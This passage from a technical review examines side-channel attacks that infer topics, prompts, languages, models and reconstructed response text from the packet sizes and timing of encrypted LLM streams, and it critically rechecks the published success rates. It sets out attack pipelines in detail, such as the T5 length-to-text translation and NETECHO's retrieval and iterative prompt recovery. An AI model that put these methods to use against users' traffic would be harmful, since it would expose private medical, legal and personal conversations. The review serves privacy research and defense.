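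McDonald and Bar Or's written summary makes the attack look somewhat more successful than their table does. They write that 17 of the 28 models exceed 98%, but in the table 12 models exceed 98% and 17 exceed 97%. The table's "Average" row gives 96.8% for DistilBERT with both signals and 97.1% for the LSTM with sizes alone, but the means of those columns are 90.7% and 89.4%. The printed figures are close to the medians, so they don't reflect how low the scores at the bottom are. Even with these corrections, most of the services leaked heavily when the researchers recorded them, which was before OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft changed their streams in response.

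More training data would probably have raised the scores further. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, the researchers collected 121,111 responses, with 9.4 background responses for every target. All three classifiers improved with more of this data, and DistilBERT came to outperform the other two.

### Did the classifiers recognise the subject?

The target questions in Whisper Leak differ from the background questions in more than their subject. Of the 100 target questions about money laundering, 83 can be answered with yes or no, and many are nearly identical. One is "Is the scheme of money laundering illegal?", and others only replace "scheme" with "system", "method", "operation" or "act". The background questions come from Quora, and most of the examples that McDonald and Bar Or print are open questions, such as "What are the best coding bootcamps?" A model asked whether something is illegal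 is likely to answer with "Yes", a definition and a list of penalties, whatever the crime. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising short questions about whether something is legal.

This can't fully explain the best scores. The other 17 target questions are open-ended, for example about the history of the law, and a typical test set would contain three or four of them. A classifier that ranked them below the background could hardly reach an AUPRC that rounds to 100.0%. Quora users also ask many yes-or-no questions, yet the classifiers for Mistral Large rejected nearly all of the background.

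The test didn't compare money laundering with closely related subjects. Hundreds of background questions like "Is tax evasion illegal?" would have shown whether the classifier could separate money laundering from other crimes. An observer looking for one forbidden subject would need that ability, because people asking about similar subjects are the most likely to trigger false alarms. The researchers also didn't test whether a classifier trained on these questions would recognise other conversations about money laundering, such as a request for help with a novel about it. They mention a wider set of questions as a possible next step.

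The description of the test also leaves unclear whether it included any Quora questions. McDonald and Bar Or say that all of them went into training and validation (the check that decides when training stops), but the scores suggest that some were kept for the test. Four of the DistilBERT results lie between 46.2% and 46.6%, just above the 46.0% share of targets in a full collection. A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 46% if the test had the same mix, as it would if the researchers had also held out a fifth of the Quora questions. In that case, the test was sound in this respect.

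Microsoft says the results came from a controlled test. The researchers' projection to traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is a target goes well beyond that test and depends on what ordinary traffic looks like.

### Telling two prompts apart by their timing

A year before Whisper Leak, Carlini and Nasr began with a much narrower task. They asked a model for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers, then tried to infer from the gaps between packets which request it had received. They compare this to closed-world website fingerprinting with only two sites.

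Their classifier is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the gaps for each prompt as a blend of bell curves. One curve might cover the pauses between groups of tokens and another the short gaps within them. For a new trace with gaps t₁, t₂ and so on, the classifier in effect compares how well the two descriptions fit:

score = Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt A) − Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt B)

Suppose that 60% of the gaps are short for prompt A and 20% for prompt B, and that an observer sees short, short, long, short. The probability of this sequence is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.086 under A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064 under B. The score is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, 2.6, and a positive score means the sequence is more likely under A. The phrase-spotting attack on calls compared a target phrase with other speech in the same way.

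On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models Carlini and Nasr tested, this method was right 94.7% of the time. With a strict threshold, it identified half of the requests without any mistakes. The two prompts produced similar timing up to about the 50th token. After that, the ordered numbers arrived in a repeating pattern of one slow token and two fast ones, while the random numbers kept a steady rhythm. On Claude 3 Opus, the first attempt was right only 60% of the time, but accuracy rose to 100% when they used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held.

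Choosing between two known prompts may look too easy to matter, but cryptographers use almost the same game to define security. An attacker names two messages, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. If p is the probability of a correct guess, the attacker's advantage is

advantage = 2p − 1

An attacker's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. Encryption counts as secure only if no practical attacker can get an advantage noticeably above 0. The attack on GPT-3.5 had an advantage of 0.89. *Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for streaming services based on indistinguishability and uses it to show that real services are insecure.

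A service can fail this test without revealing much about ordinary conversations, because the attacker may pick two prompts with unusually different traffic. Soleimani and colleagues therefore also tried to infer private attributes of users in medical and financial applications. Their attack uses the packet trace to recover the sizes of the tokens and identify which ones came from speed-ups such as speculative decoding. It was right 71% to 92% of the time on vLLM, a widely used open program for running LLMs, and 50% to 90% of the time on ChatGPT. The lower end of the ChatGPT range is hard to judge without knowing the number of possible answers, since 50% is chance for an attribute with two equally common values but five times chance for one with ten.

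Besides identifying prompts, Carlini and Nasr classified conversations by subject. On open models with five different speed-ups, they separated medical from programming conversations with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after eight replies from a simulated user. On ChatGPT's website, they asked 40 medical and programming questions 20 times each and recorded only the first response. The Gaussian model did badly on this traffic, so they trained a small convolutional network on packet sizes and times. It chose the right subject 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing.

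They limited each website recording to its first 400 packets so that the network could not classify responses by length alone. The format of the responses may still have helped, as it may have in Whisper Leak. Programs contain brackets, indentation and very short lines, and medical advice doesn't, so the network may have learned to recognise code more than the subject of programming. Two medical subjects would be harder to tell apart.

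### Recognising a question from the model's guesses

Wei and colleagues tested exactly that, with 50 questions about diseases. They assumed that a medical chatbot answers a limited list of questions and that the attacker knows the list. The attacker asks each question up to 30 times and records how many tokens arrive together, or the packet sizes that reflect this number. A random forest then learns the pattern for each question. Wei and colleagues tried four forms of speculative decoding, which differ in how they guess the next tokens:

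| Method | Source of the guesses | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Similar passages in a database | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Token sequences the model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, so even 24% is a substantial leak. REST leaks the most because it draws on a fixed database, which keeps its pattern of correct guesses stable even when the wording varies. But the methods ran on different models, ranging from 1.1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the differences in the table may not come from the methods alone.

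In one of their experiments, all 50 prompts began with "What are the symptoms of" and only the disease changed. Accuracy still reached 90.8% for LADE, 95.2% for BiLD and 99.6% for REST. The traffic pattern must therefore depend on what the answer says about the disease and not just on the type of question. This is better evidence than Whisper Leak offers that a classifier can use traffic to distinguish closely related subjects, although this one had trained on the same 50 questions.

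Accuracy fell sharply when the wording of the questions changed. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase them, so that "For how long should you take zolpidem?" became "How long is zolpidem typically prescribed for?" A classifier trained on the original wordings matched the rephrased question to the right original at most 18.8% of the time with LADE, 20% with BiLD and 40% with REST. A higher temperature helped the attacker slightly on the rephrased questions, because more varied training responses made the classifier learn something more general instead of memorising the details of nearly identical ones.

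In a still harder test, the attacker had no access to the victims' questions and trained on the symptoms of 50 common diseases that GPT-4o suggested. A guess counted as correct if the guessed disease and the real one had similar symptoms. Accuracy was 23% to 25% with LADE and BiLD and 35% to 36% with REST, compared with 6% for picking a disease at random from the attacker's list. An eavesdropper would usually be wrong but would still learn something about a patient.

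*SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on AI agents, argues that because people can ask anything, the success of such classifiers depends directly on whether the prompt was in the training data. The results of Wei and colleagues support most of this claim. But performance on unfamiliar questions stayed well above chance, and Whisper Leak's classifiers performed well on new wordings after training on 80 versions of the same question. Varied training examples can apparently make up for part of the lack of exact matches.

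Wei and colleagues also compared packet sizes with timing on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. With EAGLE and a temperature of 0.3, a classifier identified 77.6% of the questions from packet sizes and 14.4% from the gaps between packets. When they simulated a busy server, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4%, while accuracy from sizes was unaffected. Timing is much less useful for picking one question out of 50 than Carlini and Nasr's results with two prompts might suggest.

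### Which language is the model writing in?

In 2007, Wright and colleagues identified the language of a call from its packet sizes. *Time Will Tell*, by Zhang and colleagues, identifies the language of an LLM's translation from the bytes per token and the ratio of the translation's length to the original's.

A 100-byte English sentence might become 110 bytes and 30 tokens in one language, and 190 bytes and 50 tokens in another. The two translations have almost the same density, 3.7 and 3.8 bytes per token, but their lengths relative to the English are 1.1 and 1.9. Russian stands out by its length ratio because each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding. Other languages have similar length ratios but different densities. With Tower, a translation model for ten languages, either measure alone gave a precision of about 70%, and both together gave 82.5%.

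To prepare the attack, Zhang and colleagues had the model translate 1,000 sentences into each language and described the resulting cloud of points with bell-shaped distributions. They then collected several translations for one user and looked for the language whose cloud was most similar. More translations made this much easier:

| Translations observed | Average precision with Tower |
|---|---|
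| 1 | 48.0% |
| 10 | 66.3% |
| 30 | 76.5% |
| 50 | 82.5% |

With 50 translations, the attack scored 77.3% and 80.6% on two other translation models. With Tower, it made no mistakes when it named Chinese, Russian or Korean. Precision was lowest for the Romance languages, which it sometimes confused with one another. The call attack recognised the language of 66% of speakers, out of 21 possible languages, from about two minutes of speech. Much of the gap comes from writing, because languages differ greatly in their alphabets and in how tokenizers split them, and an attack on speech can't use these differences.

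The attack also worked when the observer had to estimate the number of tokens from the time the server took. With models on rented cloud servers, average precision was between 75.8% and 83.2%, about the same as with exact counts. But each server handled only one request at a time. A commercial server handles many at once, and its speed depends on how many. Zhang and colleagues propose sending regular test requests to correct for this.

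An ordinary streamed chat can also reveal its language. Carlini and Nasr asked ChatGPT for short stories in ten languages, 300 times each. From a single response, their network identified the language correctly 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o. German, Russian and Chinese were the easiest to recognise. As with calls, the language is often not very sensitive, but it can point to a user's nationality or ethnicity.

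Zhang and colleagues used the number of tokens for a second purpose, to infer a decision. In one of their tasks, a model labels two arguments "similar" or "not similar" and explains its choice. Google's Gemma 2 model tended to write longer explanations for "not similar". The attacker first asks for 100 decisions of each kind and sets a threshold that allows for the length of the input:

threshold = α × input length + β

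The constants α and β are chosen to best separate the two labels, and a response with more tokens than the threshold gets the label with the longer explanations. Over 12 such tasks, average precision was between 63.1% and 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers often include a few worked examples in their instructions to a model. When the researchers made the explanations in these examples longer for the label that the model already tended to explain at greater length, precision rose by about 15% on average. In one task, the lengths revealed almost nothing about the label.

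### New prompts in six categories

The most recent of these experiments, from September 2026, tested its classifiers only on prompts left out of their training. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of six kinds of request a user had made: a summary, code, mathematics, logic, a technical explanation or an adversarial request, meant to make the model misbehave. They ran ten prompts of each kind through ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own server. For each model, they trained a random forest on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12, rotating the groups so that every prompt was tested once.

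The length of the user's message partly revealed the task. A request for a summary includes the text to be summarised, so the median size was 1,388 bytes, compared with 77.5 for a mathematics problem. Using the requests alone, the classifier was right 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Because a user could make a request longer or shorter without changing the task, the researchers then used only the responses, and accuracy was 67.4%. With both directions of traffic, accuracy was slightly lower, at 65.1%, probably because the request lengths in the 48 training prompts were misleading for some of the new ones.

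Timing was the most informative part of the response, giving 55.4% accuracy alone, compared with 49.1% for packet sizes. In most of the other studies, sizes were more informative than timing. The researchers controlled the server and recorded real packets without the congestion of a long route, so their timing was unusually clean. Each signal also added information the other lacked, since accuracy fell to 59.0% without the size features and to 60.1% without the timing features.

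Some kinds of request were much easier to recognise than others:

| Kind of request | Recall | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 79.9% | Logic (7.9%) |
| Logic | 73.2% | Adversarial request (9.1%) |
| Adversarial request | 71.2% | Logic (8.7%) |
| Mathematics | 67.1% | Code (15.1%) |
| Technical explanation | 59.6% | Adversarial request (12.1%) |
| Code | 52.8% | Mathematics (16.2%) |

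Coding and mathematics requests both produce answers with many steps, and the models wrote these answers at similar speeds. The categories describe the user's task, not its subject, so an observer who correctly identifies a request for a summary still doesn't know whether the text was a contract or a medical report.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 60,000 responses come from only 60 prompts, ten per category. Repeating a prompt 100 times shows how much a model's answers to it vary, but not how much requests for code differ from one another. Results also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points around the average of 67.4%.

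The abstract and introduction of the same paper give a higher mean accuracy for recognising the category, 76.7%. None of the detailed results produces this number, and Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain it. It may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, because the abstract also gives a different number of recordings of cooperating AI agents from the methods section (2,838 rather than 3,970). The 67.4% is the figure to use, since the paper describes the method behind it, breaks it down by category and reports a test on new prompts.

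## Can the text of a response be reconstructed?

A classifier chooses from a list the attacker drew up in advance. Picking one of ten equally likely topics takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. A program that reconstructs text has no such list. In Weiss and colleagues' example, "She has a ____ and a ____", the missing four-letter and five-letter nouns allow 880 × 905 = 796,400 sentences. Choosing among them takes another 19.6 bits, and five such sentences in a row allow about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations. The token lengths are the same for every candidate, so the rest of the information has to come from knowing what a chatbot is likely to write.

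### Translating lengths into sentences

The 2024 attack infers token lengths from message sizes, then translates the sequence of lengths into English as if it were a foreign language. Before translating, it splits the sequence into segments. Tokens of length 1 are nearly always punctuation marks, so it splits after each one and joins any segment with fewer than ten tokens to the next.

One example in the paper is "I need more details about your rash. Where is it ..." The token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1 for the first sentence and 6, 3, 3, 1, 4, 5, 5, 3, 5, 5, 1 for the second. Apart from the opening "I", the tokens of length 1 are the full stop, the comma and the question mark. Cutting after each of these marks gives pieces of 8, 4 and 7 tokens. The first piece is too short, so under this rule the program would join it to the second. The resulting segment would end at the comma, partway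 through the second sentence, so segments match sentences only roughly.

For the translation, Weiss and colleagues used T5, a language model pretrained on tasks such as translating between human languages. They added a new word to its vocabulary for each possible token length and trained it on length sequences paired with the original text. Without this training, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded only 0.07% of the time, even when they explained the task and gave it an example.

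Two copies of T5 share the work. One translates the first segment from its lengths alone. The other translates each later segment and also receives the text already guessed for the previous one. It looks for the text R that maximises

p(R | Tᵢ, R̂ᵢ₋₁)

where Tᵢ is the sequence of lengths in segment i and R̂ᵢ₋₁ is the guess for the segment before it. Suppose that a sentence about the effects of alcohol ends in a five-letter and an eight-letter word. "Liver function", "sleep patterns" and "brain activity" all fit. If the previous sentence was about insomnia, "sleep patterns" becomes the best guess. The drawback is that a wrong guess misleads the model about the next segment. Because the output is partly random, the program translates each segment several times and keeps the version in which the model has the most confidence.

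The models were trained on GPT-4's responses, so they learned the phrases it uses often as well as general English. A version trained on ordinary web text succeeded 5% of the time, about a tenth as often as the version trained on GPT-4's responses.

### How similar is similar enough?

Few reconstructions are perfect, so the success rate depends on how the researchers measure similarity. Weiss and colleagues used three measures:

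- Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. A score of 0 means that the texts are identical.
- ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two texts share, with a maximum of 1.
- Cosine similarity compares meaning. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related meanings get similar lists.

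For two embeddings a and b, cosine similarity is

φ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their overall size. Identical texts score 1. In the paper's main results, a score above 0.9 counts as an accurate reconstruction, and a score above 0.5 means that the attacker has learned the topic.

These examples come from attacks on GPT-4's responses:

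| Original | Similarity φ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include: | 1.00 | Identical |
| Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function. | 0.66 | The same, but ending in "sleep patterns" |
| Yes, certain foods can help with mental focus and productivity. | 0.53 | The same, but ending in "weight loss and inflammation" |
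| A sentence about cider in the culture of Normandy | 0.12 | A sentence about coral bleaching |

The second row counts as a success, and an observer would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health. But the observer would be wrong about the user's concern and couldn't correct the mistake from the traffic, because "liver function" and "sleep patterns" have the same lengths. In an example from recorded ChatGPT traffic, the reconstruction replaced pigs with crocodiles and had a similarity of 0.58. In another, the reconstruction scored 0.81 although it changed the date of Walmart's founding from 1962 to 1904.

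A survey gives some support for using 0.5 as the threshold for capturing the general topic, but not for capturing the details. Weiss and colleagues showed 100 people 50 pairs of original and reconstructed sentences and asked whether the reconstruction captured the content or topic. Most participants said yes for pairs scoring above about 0.5.

### What the published success rates describe

Weiss and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 GPT-4 responses, using token lengths calculated from the text:

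| Part of the response | φ above 0.5 | φ above 0.9 | φ of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 15.1% |
| First two segments | 44.8% | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| First five segments | 38.5% | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| Whole response | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and revealed the topic of 53%. Both figures are for only the first segment of each response, which is about a twelfth of the response on average. For whole responses, the figures are 9% and 38%. *Detecting Shadow AI* repeats the 27% and 53% figures as shares of responses.

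Many accounts give slightly higher numbers, 29% and 55%, from a March 2024 preprint by Weiss and colleagues. These figures are also for first segments. For the final version, the researchers removed test prompts that closely resembled training prompts, which may explain the small drop.

First segments are the easiest to reconstruct because chatbots often begin with stock phrases. The models were good at reconstructing warnings such as "As an AI language model", which reveal little about the conversation. But chatbots also tend to repeat the user's question in their opening, as in the example about depression, so a correct first segment can reveal the most sensitive fact in the response. The published scores don't separate these two cases.

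Success also depended on the subjects in the training data. When Weiss and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo invent prompts on other topics, the success rate for first segments fell from 53% to 28%. The models still sometimes reconstructed text on a new subject perfectly, including a sentence about the effect of Greece's economic crisis on small businesses in Athens.

The researchers also tested the attack under the conditions they had observed on four services in early 2024. At busy times, some services sent several tokens together more often:

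| Service | First segments with φ above 0.5, quiet times | Busy times |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| Custom versions of ChatGPT | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Copilot website | 40.9% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI API | 17.7% | 17.7% |

Reconstruction was least successful on the API because it sent tokens in pairs, so an observer saw only the combined length of each pair. The models reconstructed some Copilot responses even though they had learned only from GPT-4 responses collected elsewhere. An attacker apparently doesn't need examples from the exact service, as long as the examples are similar in style.

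### A comparison with transcribing calls

White and colleagues' 2011 reconstruction of encrypted calls worked in much the same way. It divided the traffic into units, narrowed down what each unit could be, and used a language model to choose among the possibilities.

| Step | Calls, 2011 | LLM responses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the units | The program guesses where each phoneme begins and finds about 72% of the boundaries | Each token usually has its own message, so most boundaries are visible |
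| Identifying a unit | 45 possible phoneme labels, with uncertain evidence for each | Tens of thousands of possible tokens, but an exact length for each |
| Using knowledge of language | Models that look at runs of three phonemes or three words | A model that looks at the whole segment and the previous one |
| Scoring | METEOR, based on matching words | Mainly cosine similarity, based on meaning |

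The LLM attack has a large advantage in the first step. In calls, a missed boundary merges two sounds and causes errors in everything that depends on them. Neither attack has a clear advantage in the second step. A phoneme's packet sizes give some evidence about which sound it is, while a token's length rules out most of the vocabulary but can't distinguish between the words that remain.

The third step has changed the most. A model that processes three words at a time can correct "rock amd roll", but it can't use the subject of one sentence to decide whether the next is about a liver or a night's sleep. Weiss and colleagues considered older statistical models of this kind and found that they couldn't handle the large vocabulary of chatbot responses, which includes names and dates.

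The scores of the two attacks are not comparable, even though both studies use 0.5 as a threshold. A METEOR score of 0.5 generally means that a reader can understand the transcript, while a cosine similarity of 0.5 means only that the topic is about right. White and colleagues also switched off METEOR's synonym matching, so a different word with the same meaning earned no credit. METEOR counts matching words and cosine similarity averages over meaning, so neither gives extra weight to the words that matter most to the user. For example, the alcohol sentence with the wrong ending has eight of its ten words right, in one unbroken run, and would score roughly 0.74 on METEOR, in the range for good and fluent translations.

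Both attacks also did much better on material similar to their training data. Very few call transcripts passed the threshold unless the system had learned from other people saying the same sentence. The drop for LLM responses, from 53% to 28%, was much smaller than the drop for calls, partly because a chatbot uses the same style for every subject.

### Recovering both sides of a conversation

*What Was Your Prompt?* reconstructs the chatbot's responses rather than the user's prompts. A prompt usually travels in a single message, so an observer sees only its total size and has to guess its content from the response. In *NETECHO*, published in October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover both. They also wanted a method that works when the service sends tokens in groups, without training a new translation model for every message format.

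They assume that the attacker knows which specialised application the victim uses and can use it too. For the medical test, they took cases from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis, and asked an LLM which disease on a list best matched a patient's symptoms. For the legal test, they used contract clauses from the LEDGAR dataset, on subjects such as severability. Each test had ten topics. The attacker sends thousands of such prompts to the application and stores every prompt, response and trace in a database.

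The attack begins with a topic classifier, an LSTM like the one in Whisper Leak. Zhang and colleagues tried it with the number of tokens in each group alone, and then with the lengths of the tokens or groups as well:

| Service | Medical, group sizes only | Medical, with lengths | Legal, group sizes only | Legal, with lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek website | 73.3% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 92.9% |
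| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 93.7% | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 11.2% | 92.0% | 10.5% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on vLLM | 77.7% | 91.6% | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| vLLM API | 76.5% | 87.4% | 60.9% | 85.6% |

With lengths, the average was about 89%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Lengths helped in every case, most on GPT-4o, where the group sizes were useless on their own.

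Next, the attack uses two encoders, one for traces and one for text, to retrieve similar conversations from the database. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoders together so that a trace and the text that produced it get similar lists of numbers. The attacker encodes the victim's trace and looks for the closest stored conversations on the same topic.

A language model on the attacker's own computer then writes a response, using the retrieved conversations as examples. The program restricts the model to tokens that fit the victim's trace. If the next two tokens have five and six characters, "Hello" and " world" are allowed. If the observer knows only that the two tokens have 11 characters in total, the program heavily penalises pairs with any other total. *NETECHO* enforces the lengths during generation, whereas Weiss and colleagues' models learned to match the lengths but sometimes departed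 from them to produce a more fluent sentence.

To recover the prompt, the attack ranks the retrieved prompts by how closely their traces match the victim's. It gives this ranking and the reconstructed response to a reasoning model, which writes three new guesses that continue the trend towards the victim's prompt. The attacker sends these guesses to the real application, compares their traces with the victim's, adds the good guesses to the database, and repeats the process. In the experiments, three rounds raised the character-level similarity by 15% to 117% over the first attempt, depending on the service.

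The attack is slow but cheap. Zhang and colleagues spent about $55 on API fees and 150 hours of GPU time to attack 1,200 conversations, or 7.5 minutes per conversation.

### What does "70% recovered" mean?

*NETECHO* reports that the attack recovered 65% of the responses and 80% of the prompts in the medical test, and 80% of the responses and 55% of the prompts in the legal test. The average of these four figures is the paper's headline result, about 70% of the information in each conversation. The percentages match the average of three similarity scores, based on edit distance, shared words and cosine similarity. They don't measure the share of facts or words recovered.

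The paper also gives these scores for the conversations that the attack retrieved at the start, before it had written any text of its own. Averaging the three measures over all six services gives the following:

| | Retrieved conversations | Final reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical responses | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal responses | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |
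| Average | 60% | 71% |

Other people's conversations on the same topic therefore already "recover" about 60% of the victim's conversation. The medical prompts are an extreme case. They follow a fixed structure, and the retrieved prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victim's. Most of that score reflects the shared format, which anyone who uses the application knows. The victim wants to hide the small part that differs, such as the symptoms, and none of the three scores measures that part separately.

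Retrieval uses the victim's trace, so the 60% is not a no-information baseline. In some cases, the later steps still added a lot. On the vLLM chatbot, the character-level similarity of legal responses rose from 0.42 for the retrieved text to 0.94, so those reconstructions must contain much of the actual wording. For medical responses on DeepSeek's API, however, the reconstructions shared fewer words with the originals than the retrieved responses did (0.46 compared with 0.54), although their cosine similarity was slightly higher. The two vLLM tests were unusually favourable to the attacker, whose local model was the same as the victim's. All of these scores cover at most the first 300 tokens, and the reconstructions became less accurate as responses got longer.

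The paper's average success rate of 95% has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues took the 50% threshold from Weiss and colleagues and applied it to the average of prompt and response. In the earlier study, the threshold separated sentences on many unrelated subjects. In an application that only diagnoses diseases, two conversations can easily pass it because both list symptoms in the same format. The retrieved medical conversations passed it on average, both by cosine similarity alone and by all three scores. The topic classifier is better evidence of a privacy risk here because it has to get a specific fact right.

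### How much the attacker has to know in advance

In every main experiment, the victim's conversations came from the same dataset as the attacker's database, and the attacker knew the complete list of topics. These conditions are realistic for a curious colleague who uses the same legal software, the situation Zhang and colleagues describe, but not for someone watching a general-purpose chatbot. *SkillWatermark* likewise describes *NETECHO* as dependent on the structured vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law.

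Zhang and colleagues examined this limit by expanding the legal test to 100 topics and 80,000 conversations, with some topics far more common than others. This cost $1,000 in API fees. The classifier still identified the right topic 92% of the time for the chatbot and 80% for the API. In another test, adding the medical topics to the legal ones increased the classification error by only half a percentage point. The method can handle many more topics, provided the attacker has collected examples of each.

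They also looked at the victims' conversations that were least similar to anything in the training data. Reconstruction was worse for these, but average scores mostly stayed near or above 50%. However, these were unusual examples of known legal topics from the same dataset. Weiss and colleagues ran a harder test on new topics, and the success rate fell by almost half.

The attack can detect some of its own errors. If the classifier chooses the wrong topic, the local model usually can't generate plausible text that fits the trace, and its confidence drops. The program then tries the next most likely topics. This helps when the right topic is on the list, but in open-ended conversations it often would not be.

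### Follow-up work in 2026

Papers from 2026 more often cite these attacks or extend their methods than repeat the experiments. *SkillWatermark* calls the 2024 attack ineffective under current conditions because several providers now pad messages or batch tokens. That applies to services that hide individual token lengths, but not to chatbots that unpack the batches and pass the text on one token at a time. Pouryousef and colleagues used a large new collection of traces to infer the model and the kind of request, but did not try to recover text.

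The closest successor uses a different side channel. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that runs on the victim's own computer. A malicious program on the same machine watches how the processor's cache, a small fast memory, changes whenever the model's output becomes text. These changes don't reveal token lengths, but they let the attacker sort tokens into 64 groups. Two T5 models then translate the sequence of groups into English, one for the opening and one for the rest, as in 2024. This design also worked with another kind of signal, which suggests that the translation method is general, but it doesn't show how much current network traffic leaks.

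The study also uses another LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, instead of the 0.5 threshold to judge whether the two texts mean the same. The two methods can disagree. The judge rejected a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.53 that had changed the topic from moderate beer drinking to eating disorders among athletes. But it accepted one with a similarity of 0.45 that had replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with bacteria and fungi, while keeping the list of symptoms. An LLM judge therefore does not reliably solve the measurement problem either.

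As with *NETECHO*, narrow and structured material was generally easier to reconstruct. The judge accepted 60% to 93% of whole-response reconstructions in a medical dataset and 57% to 87% in the more varied UltraChat dataset. The attack recovered 30% of opening segments in a test on a working AI agent, compared with 62% in the matching controlled experiment.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) tries to recover the prompt given to a web research agent from the sites the agent visits, without using the response stream. It counts a guess as good if it is functionally similar to the original prompt. An observer may therefore learn what the user wanted to know even if the provider hides every token length.

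## Can the traffic identify the model, the agent or the task?

Text is hard to recover because there are so many possible sentences. An observer who only wants to know which model or agent is responding has far fewer candidates, and each may keep the same tokenizer, speed and message format for weeks. An attacker can therefore record traffic from all of them in advance, which makes this problem the most similar to website fingerprinting.

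A model's name is seldom sensitive in itself, but knowing it helps with other attacks. McDonald and Bar Or trained separate topic classifiers for each model, and Pouryousef and colleagues did the same with their classifiers for six kinds of request, so an attacker has to know the model to pick the right classifier.

### The rhythm of a model

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) considers a more benign use of model identification. A company could advertise its own advanced model, secretly forward its customers' prompts to another provider and charge more for the answers. If every model has a characteristic pattern of inter-token times, a customer could detect the forwarding from the traffic.

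The researchers began with 16 small open models on a single graphics processor. These are the average gaps for four of them, with standard deviations, in milliseconds:

| Model | Same computer | Local network | Internet, Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 ± 0.6 | 6.6 ± 5.5 | 115 ± 187 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 8.7 ± 5.4 | 115 ± 159 |
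| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

On the same computer, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B are easy to tell apart. Over the internet, their averages are the same. If a packet leaves at time t and arrives after a constant delay plus a random variation ε, the observer measures

gapᵢ = (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

The constant delay cancels out, so distance alone can't explain the long gaps in the last column. The connection probably bundled many tokens into each packet.

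A neural network trained on the raw gaps and packet sizes memorised its training data and failed on new traces. So the researchers computed 36 features over half-second windows, such as the peak rate and the regularity of the gaps, and gave them to an LSTM. It recognised most of the 16 models over the internet with F1 scores above 85%, but often confused the closely related Phi models. Zhang and colleagues say in *NETECHO* that this method uses only timing, but several of the features also depend on packet size.

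For their main test, Alhazbi and colleagues recorded traffic from ten commercial models on the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, with about 50 minutes of training traffic for each model. The classifier's average F1 score was 85% on traffic from another day, 74% when they trained it in Qatar and tested it in Sweden, and 71% on traffic through a virtual private network.

Most mistakes were between models from the same company. This seriously limits the classifier's use to an ordinary eavesdropper, who can usually identify the company from the server's address and needs the classifier only to choose among its models. A customer of the dishonest reseller sees only the reseller's address, so even telling companies apart would help. But the researchers didn't record any traffic through a reseller, whose server could regroup the tokens before passing them on. They assume the reseller wouldn't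 disguise the timing, because delays would make customers suspicious.

### Which features identify a model?

Pouryousef and colleagues worked with cleaner recordings, from ten open models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters on their own server. Their random forest used 168 features and was right 95.7% of the time on prompts it had not seen, compared with 10% for guessing. They then retrained it with one family of features at a time, and again with everything except that family:

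| Feature family | Number of features | Accuracy with this family only | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Ordering | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

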